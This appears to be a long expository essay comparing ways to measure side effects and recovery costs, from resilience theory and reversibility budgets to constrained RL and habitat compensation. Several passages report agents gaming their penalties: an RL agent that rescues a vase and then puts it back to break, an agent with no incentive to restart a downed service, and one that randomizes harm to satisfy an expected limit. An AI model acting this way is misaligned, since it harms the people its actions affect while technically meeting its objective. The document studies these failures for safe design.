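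*A Mathematical Framework for Resilience* (2018) defines a system as recovered once its state and controls become acceptable and stay that way permanently. By that definition, a service that comes back up for one time step and then fails again has not yet recovered.

Recovery can be slow even when it is certain, as a model of a real fishery shows. In *Recovering viable fisheries*, Martinet, Thébaud and Doyen (2006) studied the boats that catch nephrops, a small lobster, in the Bay of Biscay. They counted the fishery as viable if the stock was at least 5,000 tons, the fleet had at least 100 boats, and each boat made a profit of at least 130,000 euros. In their model, at most ten boats could enter or leave per period.

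Under the policy that maximised long-run profit, the modelled fishery settled at 190 boats and 19,000 tons, with a profit of 222,000 euros per boat, wherever it began. This took between 3 and 25 years, during which the boats had no guaranteed profit. When the fleet started too large, the policy alternated between no fishing and as much fishing as possible. The return probability is 1 from every starting point, but a boat owner could go bankrupt long before a 25-year recovery ended. Martinet and colleagues warn that such transitions could end in the economic extinction of the fishery or in social unrest, outcomes that the model of stock and profit leaves out.

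For the four actions, the time of crisis depends on which states are acceptable. If only home is acceptable, it equals the restoration time. If every state with a harm of 0 is acceptable, it is still 1 for Pain and 50 for Outage, but it falls to 0 for Repair and Scratch. This second choice permits the scratch that nobody will ever see, which no version of the return-probability criterion did. However, it requires the designer to say which states are harmful, and it counts a step in any harmful state equally, whether the harm is agony or mild inconvenience.

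Bayen and Rapaport do replace the jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth function of the distance $d$ from the acceptable set,

$$1 - e^{-d^2/2\varepsilon},$$

which gives less weight to states just outside it. They do this to make the optimal control easier to calculate, and they recover the original measure by letting ε shrink to 0. The finite-horizon version in Bayen and Pfeiffer (2019), in *Second-order analysis for the time crisis problem*, adds a separate cost for the state in which the system ends up. A designer could use that term to distinguish an outage that is over by the end from one that isn't, but every step of crisis along the way would still count as 1.

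### Discounted reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' reachability measure already includes a correction for time. With a discount factor $\gamma_r$ below 1, a return that is certain to take $n$ steps has a reachability of $\gamma_r^{\,n}$, so the unreachability penalty is

$$1 - \gamma_r^{\,n} .$$

With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the penalty equals the probability that an emergency would strike before restoration is complete, if it had a 1 per cent chance of striking at each step. The table gives the penalty for each of the four actions, measured immediately after the agent has acted, with home as the baseline.

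| Action | Steps until restoration | $\gamma_r = 0.9$ | $\gamma_r = 0.99$ | $\gamma_r = 0.999$ | $\gamma_r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Repair | 5 | 0.410 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Outage | 50 | 0.995 | 0.395 | 0.049 | 0 |
| Scratch | Never | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Discounting handles slow recovery quite well. The outage now receives a substantial penalty instead of none, and a small chance of never returning no longer makes the measure infinite. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the penalty is 0.91 for the broken machine and 0.13 for the wandering marker, so the marker is the lesser problem under discounting, as it is under the deadline. However, very long recoveries look permanent. A recovery that takes 1,000 steps has a penalty of 0.99996, almost the same as the penalty for Scratch.

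The penalty still treats Pain as almost harmless. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, Pain's penalty is about a fortieth of Outage's, although the harm function assigns Pain 100 units of harm in total and Outage only 50. It is also about a fifth of the penalty for Repair, which hurts nobody. Changing the discount factor doesn't help, because Pain has the shortest restoration time and so the lowest penalty at every $\gamma_r$ below 1. More generally, any test that depends only on restoration time and favours shorter times must permit Pain if it permits Repair or Outage. The number of victims doesn't affect the penalty either. It would still be 0.01 if an action inflicted the same pain on a hundred people who all recovered after one step.

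The gap widens if the agent receives the penalty again at every step until restoration. The total penalty is then 0.01 for Pain, 0.15 for Repair and 10.9 for Outage, so the penalty for Outage is over a thousand times as large as the penalty for Pain.

### The agent that put the vase back

Discounting penalizes the agent for reversible changes, which can have an unwelcome effect when the changes are good. Krakovna and colleagues found this in a small grid world where a vase on a conveyor belt breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The agent should take the vase off and then leave it alone.

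Krakovna and colleagues' inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. They multiply the penalty by a scaling factor β and apply it at every step.

They trained the agent with tabular Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each state and updates it after every step. Each run had 10,000 episodes, and the agent explored less and less over the first 9,000. For each type of penalty, they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that worked best. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and compared discount factors of 0.99 and 1. On their scale, 1 means the agent behaved as intended and 0 means it did the undesired thing.

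An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while an agent with the inaction baseline and a discounted unreachability penalty scored 0. The second agent took the vase off the belt, collected its 50 points and put the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

None of the eight values of β helped because the vase breaks in the baseline. An agent that has rescued the vase is therefore in a different state from the baseline, and it is penalized at every step until the vase breaks. If it would take four steps to put the vase back and have it break, the penalty is $1 - 0.99^4$, or about 0.04, multiplied by β. After the rescue, the agent already has its points and loses none by moving, so even a tiny β makes it worthwhile to put the vase back.

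Without discounting, the agent did not do this. It could still break the vase after rescuing it, so the undiscounted penalty for the rescue was 0 and there was nothing to offset. The same contrast appeared with relative reachability, a measure of how many states have become harder to reach, when it counted only losses. A version that also penalized gains led to offsetting even without discounting, presumably because an intact vase leaves more possibilities open than a broken one.

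The problem extends beyond the vase example. Suppose a storm cuts off a town's power and an agent earns a reward for restoring it. The power stays off in the inaction baseline, so a discounted penalty meant to discourage outages gives the agent a reason to cut the power again after collecting the reward.

Comparing with the starting state instead would avoid this in the vase world, where every penalty with that baseline worked well. But another of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds is a restaurant with a sushi dish on a moving belt. There, relative reachability with the starting-state baseline made the agent take the dish off the belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because the agent had a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including changes caused by other people.

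Their solution is the stepwise inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had replaced only its last action with doing nothing. The agent incurs one penalty for taking the vase off the belt, because the vase would otherwise still be there. At the next step, the baseline starts from a world in which the vase is already safe, so leaving it alone incurs no penalty and putting it back incurs a new one.

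Comparing only the present states would miss delayed effects, because a vase that the agent has just put on the belt is still intact, and when it breaks later, it breaks in the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two imagined futures, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, in which the agent does nothing from then on. The stepwise version of the unreachability penalty is

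$$1 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, R(s_{t+k};\, s'_{t+k}) ,$$

where $s_{t+k}$ and $s'_{t+k}$ are the states $k$ steps into the two futures, and γ is the ordinary discount factor. With this baseline, all the penalties they tested avoided offsetting in the vase world, with or without discounting.

The stepwise baseline also removes a useful incentive for the agent to repair damage it has caused. Suppose the agent has caused an outage that will last until it restarts the service. It has already been penalized for this, and from the next step on, the baseline includes the outage. Leaving the service down then adds no further penalty, whereas restarting it counts as a change and incurs a small one. The inaction baseline would have given the agent an incentive to repair the damage, for the same reason that it gave the agent an incentive to break the vase. Neither baseline distinguishes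 damage that the agent should undo from an improvement that it should leave in place.

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point means a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee over the seats does not count as a side effect.

### Systems that get worse before they recover

A system can be certain to recover by itself and still get much worse first. Ecologists have studied this because they traditionally described ecosystems by their stability. *Bounds on Transient Instability for Complex Ecosystems* describes stability as a long-term concept, about whether a system will at some point return to its state before a disturbance. This is very close to the return-probability criterion, except that the system doesn't need anyone to steer it back.

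In 1997 the ecologists Michael Neubert and Hal Caswell proposed measuring the short-term response as well. For a system near a stable equilibrium, they defined reactivity as the fastest rate at which any small disturbance can initially grow. If reactivity is positive, some disturbances push the system further from equilibrium before it returns.

The calculation is short for a linear system $\dot{x} = Mx$, where $x$ is the deviation from equilibrium and $M$ is a matrix. The system is stable if all the eigenvalues of $M$ have negative real parts. As *Epidemicity conditions in spatial models of infectious diseases* explains, Neubert and Caswell showed that the reactivity is the largest eigenvalue of a different matrix, $(M + M^{T})/2$. For example, take

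$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are −1 and −2, so every disturbance dies out. The reactivity is the largest eigenvalue of

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 5 \\ 5 & -2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is about 3.5, so some disturbances grow at first. The entry 10 is responsible, because it means that any deviation in the second quantity feeds strongly into the first.

Now disturb only the second quantity, by 1 unit. The deviations at time $t$ are

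$$x_1(t) = 10\,(e^{-t} - e^{-2t}), \qquad x_2(t) = e^{-2t} .$$

The second deviation shrinks from the start, but the first rises from 0 to a peak of 2.5 at $t = \ln 2$, or about 0.69. The total distance from equilibrium, $\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$, first dips by about 2 per cent and then climbs to 2.51. It stays below its original value of 1 only after about $t = 2.2$.

Restoration time depends only weakly on how bad the peak is. Such a system approaches equilibrium without ever reaching it, so it counts here as restored once it is within 0.01. When the entry is 10, this takes about 6.9 units of time. When the entry is 100, the peak is ten times as high, at 25, but restoration takes only 2.3 units longer. The eigenvalues of $M$ are the same in both cases, so the usual ecological measure of return time, which depends only on the slowest rate of return, does not change. Lutscher (2019) makes the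 general point that reactivity and the rate of return are uncorrelated.

Reactive systems seem to be common, at least among models. Neubert, Caswell and Solow (2008), in *Reactivity and the transient responses of ecological systems to perturbations*, report high reactivity in models ranging from nutrient cycles in lakes and forests to predators and their prey. *Functional motifs in food webs and networks* uses a theorem about eigenvalues to show that a large system can't be less reactive than its parts, so one reactive group of species is enough to make a whole food web reactive. Even if an agent correctly predicts that a small change it makes to such a system will die out, the change may cause a large disruption first.

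However, reactivity is not a purely factual measure of that disruption. Lutscher notes that, unlike stability, it depends on how one measures distance. In the example, one unit of the first quantity counts as much as one unit of the second. If each unit of the second counted ten times as much, the original disturbance would have size 10, the first quantity would still peak at 2.5, and the reactivity would be about −0.8, so no disturbance would grow. The populations would behave exactly as before. Whether things got worse before they got better would depend on how bad an excess of one species is compared with an excess of the other.

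## Counting the cost of restoration

A quick recovery can still be very expensive. Discounted reachability depends only on how many steps the return takes, so at $\gamma_r = 0.99$ the penalty for Repair is an eighth of the penalty for Outage, although rebuilding the wall costs 200 times as much as restarting the service. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this gap with the example of a state that the agent can reach in one step, but only by incurring a large negative reward. They suggest adding a term for reward costs.

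They do not specify the term. A simple version subtracts the cost of the return, $C_\pi(x;y)$, multiplied by a weight λ:

$$R_c(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, E\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)} - \lambda\, C_\pi(x;y)\right].$$

With λ = 0.001, the penalty $1 - R_c$ is 0.011 for Pain, 0.249 for Repair and 0.396 for Outage, so the penalty for Repair now reflects its expense. With λ = 0.01, rebuilding the wall would subtract 2 from a return that is worth less than 1. The best policy is then to leave the wall cracked, and Repair gets the maximum penalty of 1, the same as Scratch. The result depends heavily on λ, which sets how much money a step of delay is worth. A designer who does not want to choose that exchange rate can put a separate limit on the cost.

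### Reversal within a budget

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines such a limit for automated planning, where a program searches for actions that lead to a goal. The paper's models list the possible outcomes of each action without probabilities, and every action has a positive cost.

An action is weakly reversible if, after each of its possible outcomes, some sequence of events leads back to the state where the agent took the action. It is strongly reversible if some policy is certain to return to that state eventually. This certainty assumes fairness, which means that if the agent repeats an action forever, each possible outcome keeps occurring. If every possible outcome has a fixed positive probability, strong reversibility means that the probability of return is 1, and weak reversibility means that it is above 0 after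 each outcome.

Canonaco and colleagues then attach a cost to each kind of reversal. For a single starting state, let $s'$ stand for a possible outcome of the action and ρ for a route back that the reverse policy allows. The best-case and worst-case reversal costs are

$$\text{best} = \max_{s'}\, \min_{\rho}\, c(\rho), \qquad \text{worst} = \max_{s'}\, \max_{\rho}\, c(\rho),$$

where $c(\rho)$ is the total cost of the actions along the route. An action is k-bounded weakly reversible if some reverse policy has a best-case cost of at most $k$. It is k-bounded strongly reversible if some policy that guarantees the return has a worst-case cost of at most $k$.

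The worst-case cost is finite only if the policy can never make the agent visit the same state twice before it returns. Otherwise the agent may repeat the loop any number of times, adding to the cost each time. Fairness ensures that the agent eventually leaves the loop, but doesn't limit the number of repetitions. If each attempt to repair the broken machine costs 1 and has a one in a thousand chance of success, the best-case cost is 1, the average is 1,000, and the worst case has no upper bound.

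### Undoing an order

The paper's running example is an agent that shops online. It can search for a product, add it to the cart or remove it, and place an order. It can also cancel the order before the seller ships it, or return the product afterwards. Each action costs 1, except returning a product, which costs 10. Adding a product to the cart may fail because the product has become unavailable, and the agent then has to search again.

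After trying to add an item to the cart, the agent can restore the earlier situation with a single action of cost 1. It removes the item if the attempt succeeded, or searches for another candidate if the attempt failed. Adding is therefore 1-bounded strongly reversible.

Placing an order is harder to undo. If the order has not shipped, the agent cancels it, searches again and puts the item back in the cart, at a cost of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If it has shipped, the agent must return the item instead of cancelling the order, so the cost is 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. The best-case cost is 12, because the definition assumes that the steps to undo the order go well, but not that the order is still unshipped.

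The worst case has no bound. Each time the attempt to add the item fails, the agent pays 2 more for another search and another attempt, so after $n$ failures the total is

$$12 + 2n .$$

Suppose each attempt fails with probability $p$. The average cost of undoing a shipped order is then $12 + 2p/(1-p)$, which is about 12.2 if one attempt in ten fails and 210 if 99 in a hundred do. Both cases are classified as strongly reversible at unbounded cost, so the classification is little help in estimating the agent's expected cost. Canonaco and colleagues leave out expected costs because their models contain no probabilities.

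The figure of 12 also depends on what counts as restoration. Two of the twelve units come from putting the item back in the cart, which a customer who regrets the purchase probably doesn't want. If the goal were only to have no order, returning the item would be enough, and the worst-case cost would be 10.

### The benchmark

Canonaco and colleagues tested their method on 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning problems. They looked for a single reverse policy that works for every state in which the agent can take the action, which is more demanding than finding a way back from one known state. An action that paints a wall white, whatever its colour was, has no such policy, because the agent cannot tell from the white wall which colour to restore. They used this kind of argument to show that 693 of the actions could not be strongly reversible in this sense, and searched for reverse policies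 only for the other 1,178.

| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Reversal possible | 900 |
| of these: guaranteed, with a finite worst-case cost | 383 |
| of these: guaranteed, with no bound on the cost found | 506 |
| of these: no guaranteed reversal found | 10 |
| of these: separate policies found but not combined | 1 |
| Irreversible | 158 |
| Unclassified | 813 |

The benchmark is weak evidence about how common unbounded recovery is. Of the 506 actions in that group, 504 come from a single problem about air travel, ZenoTravel. In the other 19 problems, 383 of the 396 actions with a possible reversal have a finite worst-case cost. The ZenoTravel result does show what the new distinction adds, since an earlier study by Med and colleagues classified the same 504 actions only as strongly reversible.

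The size of the budget hardly mattered for guaranteed reversal. When every action cost 1, no finite worst-case cost exceeded 2. Under two other cost models, in which actions cost more if they involved more variables or had more possible outcomes, none exceeded 4. Any budget of 4 or more would have accepted all 383 finite cases and none of the 506 unbounded ones. Canonaco and colleagues point out that these costs are artificial. Real recovery costs may vary much more.

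A quicker test can show that an action can't be reversed within a cost of $k$, without finding a route back. To return to its starting state, the agent must at least reach a state in which it could take the action again. If a lower bound on the cost of reaching such a state is above $k$, no return within $k$ exists. With unit costs, this test ruled out a return for 788 of the 1,178 actions at $k = 1$ but only 64 at $k = 10$. Actions the test doesn't rule out may still have no return within $k$.

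Canonaco and colleagues acknowledge that the search uses only the variables in the action's own preconditions, so it may miss a lower-cost route. The finite costs are therefore upper bounds on the true minimum, and some of the 506 unbounded cases may have a bounded reversal that the method missed. The method can also find a separate policy for each outcome and still fail to combine them, which does not prove that no combined policy exists. The 813 unclassified actions, more than two fifths of the total, may or may not be reversible.

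### What a change of mind costs

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply a similar idea to AI agents that use tools such as email and booking services. They consider a user who changes the request while the agent is at work, and ask what the agent must pay to adapt. They divide actions into four classes:

- An idempotent action, such as reading a file, changes nothing in the world.
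- A reversible action has an exact inverse, as deleting a new file undoes its creation.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can leave things acceptable under the new request. The agent can correct an email or cancel a ticket for a fee.
- For an irreversible action, no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive.

Zhai and colleagues' "irreversibility cost principle" gives the cost of each class of action when an earlier action conflicts with a new request. An idempotent action costs nothing to undo, and a reversible one costs whatever its inverse costs. A compensable action has a positive cost that no algorithm can avoid once the agent has acted. After an irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy the new request. They conclude that better planning won't remove these costs but better tools might, such as a booking service with a built-in way to cancel.

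Each part of the principle follows directly from the definitions, so its usefulness depends on the classes, and repair does not fit them well. Rebuilding restores the wall exactly, so the damage counts as "reversible". Zhai and colleagues describe the cost of reversing such actions as typically small, but rebuilding the wall costs 200. A ticket cancelled for a fee of 5 would be in the class that is supposed to cost more.

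Zhai and colleagues define the total cost of adapting as the cost of compensation plus the cost of abandoned work. In their main experiment, they compared an agent that went back only as far as the first conflicting action with one that undid everything and started again. The first agent discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps and the second discarded 11.41, with results of about the same quality. But the first agent used about 17 per cent more tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, so which method was more efficient depends on whether one counts discarded steps or computation. The tools were simulated, so nobody outside the experiment was affected.

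With real tools, other people would be affected before the agent corrected its mistake. Suppose an agent emails fifty people the wrong meeting place and corrects it an hour later. The compensation is one more email, and the formula gives it the same cost whether everyone was still at home or half of them had already crossed the city, because it has no term for wasted journeys.

### A budget of 10

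The same omission decides the verdicts on the four actions. Give the agent a budget of 10, so that it may take an action only if restoration is certain to cost no more than that:

| Action | Cost of restoration | Within a budget of 10 | Total harm before restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 1 | Yes | 100 |
| Outage | 1 | Yes | 50 |
| Repair | 200 | No | 0 |
| Scratch | No restoration possible | No | 0 |

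The agent may take the two actions that hurt people but not the two that hurt nobody. Changing the budget does not fix this. Every budget from 1 to 199 gives the same result, a budget of 200 also permits Repair, and a budget below 1 forbids all four actions.

As its designers intended, the correction counts the large sum needed to rebuild the wall, which the return-probability criterion left out. But it doesn't count the harm done before restoration. The 1 unit for Pain covers looking after the victim once the pain is over, and it would be 1 unit however bad the pain had been. Likewise, restarting the service takes the same effort whether ten people or ten million depended on it.

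Restoration cost, unlike restoration time, sometimes rises with the number of victims. If an action hurts a hundred people and each needs care that costs 1, restoration costs 100 and the agent is not allowed to take the action. If it hurts ten people, restoration costs 10 and the agent is allowed to take it, although the harm adds up to 1,000. The budget also applies to each action separately, so an agent that inflicts Pain a thousand times, restoring the victim each time, never exceeds it.

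Giving Outage a cost of 1 assumes that waiting for the service to come back adds no cost. In the models of Canonaco and colleagues, every action has a positive cost, so if a designer represented each step of waiting as an action of cost 1, the total would be about 50 and Outage would fail. The budget would then cover time as well as expense. Pain would still pass because it ends after one step.

Minimizing the cost of restoration can even increase the harm. Suppose the agent could also end the outage by calling an emergency engineer, who charges 8 and restores the service in 5 steps. Both options are within the budget, but a planner that minimizes cost will choose the ordinary restart, which saves 7 but causes users 50 units of harm instead of 5.

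For Repair, the budget may overstate the loss. The wall is in an empty building, and if its owner is content to leave it cracked, nobody spends the 200. The cost of restoration measures an actual loss only if somebody pays it or needs the thing restored.

Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask for human approval when an action has no acceptable cost bound. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) gives a warning relevant to such a rule: an action that somebody can later compensate for may still cause serious harm first.

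### The cost of a turbid lake

Ecology offers a measure that does count the time away. Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, considers a system with some property worth keeping, such as clear water in a lake. A disturbance moves the system to a new state $y$, and $c(y)$ is the lowest cost at which any available policy can restore the property within a set period. Martin defines resilience as the inverse of this cost, in the worst case among the disturbances one expects:

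$$\text{resilience} = \frac{1}{\max_{y} c(y)} .$$

If the property is never lost, the cost is 0 and resilience is infinite. If no policy can restore it in time, the cost is infinite and resilience is 0.

Her example is a lake that receives phosphorus from farms. Too much phosphorus makes the water turbid, and the lake bed can release more of it, which keeps the water turbid. If $P$ is the phosphorus in the water and $L$ the input from farming, the model is

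$$\frac{dP}{dt} = L - bP + \frac{P^8}{1 + P^8} .$$

The second term is the phosphorus the lake loses, and the third is the phosphorus the lake bed releases. This release rises steeply around $P = 1$ and never exceeds 1.

The loss rate $b$ determines whether the lake can recover. With $b = 0.4$, a lake at $P = 2.5$ loses 1 unit of phosphorus per unit of time, and its bed releases almost exactly as much, so the lake stays turbid even if farming stops completely. With $b = 0.8$, the lake loses phosphorus faster than its bed releases it when inputs are low enough, so the water clears. But inputs have to fall well below the level at which the water first became turbid, an effect known as hysteresis. With $b = 2$, the water clears once inputs fall back below that level.

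The manager in Martin's model can reduce the inputs only gradually, and farmers lose money if inputs fall below a minimum. Martin tries two cost functions. The first is the time that the lake spends turbid, with no loss to farmers allowed. The best policy is then to cut inputs to the farmers' minimum as fast as possible and hold them there. The second is a weighted sum of the turbid time and the farmers' losses. With this function, the best policy is to cut inputs below the minimum for a while, so that the lake clears sooner, and then raise them again. The cut is deeper when turbid time has more weight. With $b = 0.8$, the second cost is finite from every state, but with $b = 0.4$ it is infinite from some states, whatever the weights.

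Martin counts what the lake's users and the farmers put up with while the lake recovers. She leaves out what the manager spends on changing the inputs, because the institution in charge bears those costs and she treats them as external. Her measure is therefore nearly the reverse of a budget on restoring actions, in which Canonaco and colleagues count what the agent spends on getting back. Her method would ignore the 200 spent on rebuilding the wall. For the outage, it would count the 50 steps without service but not the effort of the restart.

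Martin describes her model as stylised. It ignores the slow build-up of phosphorus in mud and soil, treats disturbances as isolated events, and uses parameters that are hard to estimate for a real lake. A later paper, *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* (2013), adapts the approach to systems with random disturbances. But choosing the cost function is a more basic difficulty, because somebody has to decide how many weeks of turbid water are as bad as a given loss to farmers.

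### Charging the suffering to the restoring actions

A defender of budgets can answer that costs need not be financial. Canonaco and colleagues say that in a real application the costs should reflect the burden of recovery, including elapsed time, risk and the user's effort. Suffering could be added to that list. If caring for the victim of Pain costs 1 unit, adding 100 for the pain itself raises the cost to 101, and a budget of 10 then forbids Pain.

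This gives the right verdict, but it attaches the harm to the restoration rather than to the state that causes it. The victim suffers because of the state they are in, and looking after them ends the suffering. This matters when the length of the suffering can vary. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 51 for restarting the service, made up of 1 for the work and 50 for the expected harm to users. An agent that leaves the service down for 1,000 steps before restarting it gets the same penalty as one that restarts it after one step, although users have suffered 1,000 units of harm during the longer outage.

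The charge also creates a bad incentive if the agent uses the same costs to decide what to do. Restarting the service costs 51 and leaving it down costs nothing, so an agent that minimizes its costs will never restart it. Before the designer added the users' suffering to the cost of restarting, the agent would have saved only 1 by leaving the service down.

Some harms end without any restoring action to which a planning model could assign a cost. A pain may fade, for example, so that the victim recovers without the agent's help. The designer would then have to add a "wait" action and include the pain in its cost. But waiting beside someone in agony would need a different cost from waiting in an empty room, although the agent does the same thing in both cases.

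The designer can solve all these problems by letting the cost depend on the state as well as on the action:

$$c'(s,a) = c(a) + h(s),$$

where $h(s)$ is the harm in state $s$. If the agent must choose some action at every step, even if only to wait, the total cost of a route back now includes all the harm along it. Pain costs 101 and Outage 51, and every step of delay in restarting the service adds another unit. A planner could handle this by treating "wait beside the victim" and "wait in an empty room" as separate actions. The budget now protects people, but only because the designer has supplied a harm function and added it up over the time away.

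The reward term that Krakovna and colleagues suggest could work the same way, since rewards in their model already depend on both the state and the action. If the reward function assigns −100 to the painful state, the cost of returning from that state includes those 100 units. But a reward function that leaves out the vase may also leave out the victim's pain, and the cost of returning is then only 1.

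## Counting the harm done before recovery

A designer who has a harm function does not need to attach suffering to any restoring action. It is simpler to add up how bad things are at each step until they are back to normal. Interim harm is the harm suffered between the damaging action and restoration. If $s_1$ is the state just after the action and restoration takes $N$ steps, the expected interim harm is

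$$I_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{N} h(s_t)\Big],$$

where π is the policy the agent actually follows, so the sum includes any delay that the agent could have avoided.

If every step away from home has a harm of 1, the total harm before restoration equals the restoration time. If only unacceptable states have a harm of 1 and all others have 0, the total is the time spent in crisis before restoration. A more detailed harm function can also distinguish agony from inconvenience.

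### A limit on total harm

To turn this number into a rule, a designer can use a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. This is an MDP with a separate cost function and a limit on the expected total cost. The standard reference is a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman. In the version that *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the agent solves

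$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d .$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected total discounted reward, $J_c$ is the expected total discounted cost, and $d$ is the limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses undiscounted sums over a fixed number of steps. If the cost at each step is $h(s_t)$ and the sum runs long enough to include the recovery, the constraint limits the harm done before recovery.

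Unlike a penalty in the reward, a limit on expected harm cannot be outweighed by a larger reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent with a penalty of −100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. The exploring agent with the bonus of 120 for trying Pain had this problem. Under a limit of 60 on expected harm, it is not allowed to inflict Pain with certainty, however large the bonus.

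Programs often solve such problems with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which works like a price per unit of harm:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_{\pi}\; \big(J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big).$$

The penalty weight on harm rises as long as the agent exceeds the limit. At a weight of 1, Pain is still worth 20 to the exploring agent, but at 1.2 it is worth nothing. The designer no longer has to guess the right weight, but must choose the limit. The method also needs a harm function, although *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) proposes learning both the harm function and the limit.

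Because the limit applies to expected harm, the agent can satisfy it by choosing at random whether to inflict Pain. If it inflicts Pain with probability 0.6 and otherwise waits, the expected harm is exactly 60 and the expected bonus is 72. This is the best policy the constraint allows, even though it leaves somebody in agony six times in ten. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a chemical process that must not overheat. The constraint limits average overheating over many runs but does not prohibit it in any one of them.

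*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) contrasts the CMDP with two stricter rules. One is a hard limit at every time step. The other is a chance constraint, which requires the system to stay in safe states throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. A designer could likewise require total harm to stay below 60 in at least 99 per cent of runs, so that the agent could inflict Pain in at most one run in a hundred.

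### The four actions compared

The table sets interim harm beside the earlier measures, with restoration following as originally described. The last column adds what people spend on restoration.

| Action | Return probability | Restoration time | Restoration cost | Interim harm | Interim harm plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Outage | 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| Repair | 1 | 5 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
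| Scratch | 0 | Never | Impossible | 0 | 0 |
| **Worst action** | Scratch | Scratch | Scratch | Pain | Repair |

Under all three earlier measures, Scratch scores worst and Pain scores best or ties for best. Interim harm reverses this ranking. A limit of 60 forbids Pain and permits the other three actions, as long as the agent does not gamble. If a hundred people suffered the same pain, the interim harm would be 10,000.

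Adding restoration cost makes Repair the worst, at 200. Scratch stays at 0 because nobody can restore the panel, so there is no restoration cost to add. The example measures money and suffering in the same units, which fixes an exchange rate between them, and whether rebuilding an empty building's wall is worse than a step of agony depends on that rate. A designer who rejects the rate can give harm and expense separate cost functions, since a CMDP can have several, each with its own limit. With limits of 60 on harm and 150 on expense, Pain exceeds the harm limit and Repair exceeds the expense limit.

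### The resilience triangle

Earthquake engineers have used a measure of this kind for more than twenty years. In 2003 Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed drawing the performance of a community's infrastructure as a curve over time. Poulin and Kane (2021), in *Infrastructure Resilience Curves*, trace the idea to that paper and review 273 publications on such curves. In the original version, performance drops at once when the earthquake strikes and then recovers in a roughly straight line, so the missing part of the graph is a triangle. If $Q(t)$ is performance as a percentage of normal, the loss between the earthquake at $t_0$ and full recovery at $t_1$ is

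$$\int_{t_0}^{t_1} \big(100 - Q(t)\big)\, dt .$$

If a hospital loses 60 per cent of its capacity and recovers steadily over 10 days, the total loss is the area of a triangle, ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 percentage-point-days, equal to three days of complete closure. Later researchers allowed for other shapes, because failures can spread after the first shock and repairs may be delayed. Measures based on this area remain common, according to *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026), a review of how linked electricity, gas and heating networks withstand extreme weather.

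The area is the same sum as interim harm, with $100 - Q(t)$ as the harm function, so how well it measures harm depends on what the engineers choose as $Q$. Poulin and Kane distinguish between a system's capacity, the amount of service it delivers, and the quality of that service. If a power cut hits an office district at night, capacity falls to zero but almost nobody goes without electricity they wanted. Capacity is the most common choice in the literature, and Poulin and Kane think it is more suitable for people who run the infrastructure than for people who depend on it.

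The choice of measure can change what engineers recommend. In one comparison that Poulin and Kane cite, two measures of the same simple system led to different repair strategies. Even the number of customers without power is a crude measure of harm, since it counts a house where somebody relies on a breathing machine the same as an empty holiday home.

### Paying for the years in between

In the United States, anyone who damages a natural habitat can owe compensation for the time it takes to recover. Regulations from 1986 under CERCLA, the federal law on releases of hazardous substances, allow damages to include the value lost before recovery (interim losses) as well as the cost of recovery projects, according to the Office of Response and Restoration's *Scaling Compensatory Restoration*. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the public trustee for coastal and marine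 resources, explains how to calculate the compensation in *Habitat Equivalency Analysis* (1995). A claim has three parts: the cost of restoring the habitat, compensation for interim losses and the reasonable cost of assessing the damage.

Those responsible pay for the interim losses by creating or improving habitat elsewhere. Habitat equivalency analysis works out how much, in four steps:

1. Estimate how much the damaged habitat loses each year until it recovers.
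2. Estimate how much each acre of a replacement project will gain over its lifetime.
3. Choose the size of the project so that total gains equal total losses.
4. Work out what the project costs, or set the standards it must meet if those responsible carry it out themselves.

Suppose an oil spill completely destroys 10 acres of marsh, which then recover at a steady rate over 10 years. The loss is again a triangle, with an area of ½ × 10 × 10 = 50 acre-years. NOAA discounts losses by 3 per cent a year because it assumes people prefer to have a resource now rather than later. The average loss is 9.5 acres in the first year, 8.5 in the second and so on down to 0.5 in the tenth. Multiplying each year's loss by NOAA's discount factor for that year (1, 0.971, 0.943 and so on) and adding the results gives 46.1 discounted acre-years.

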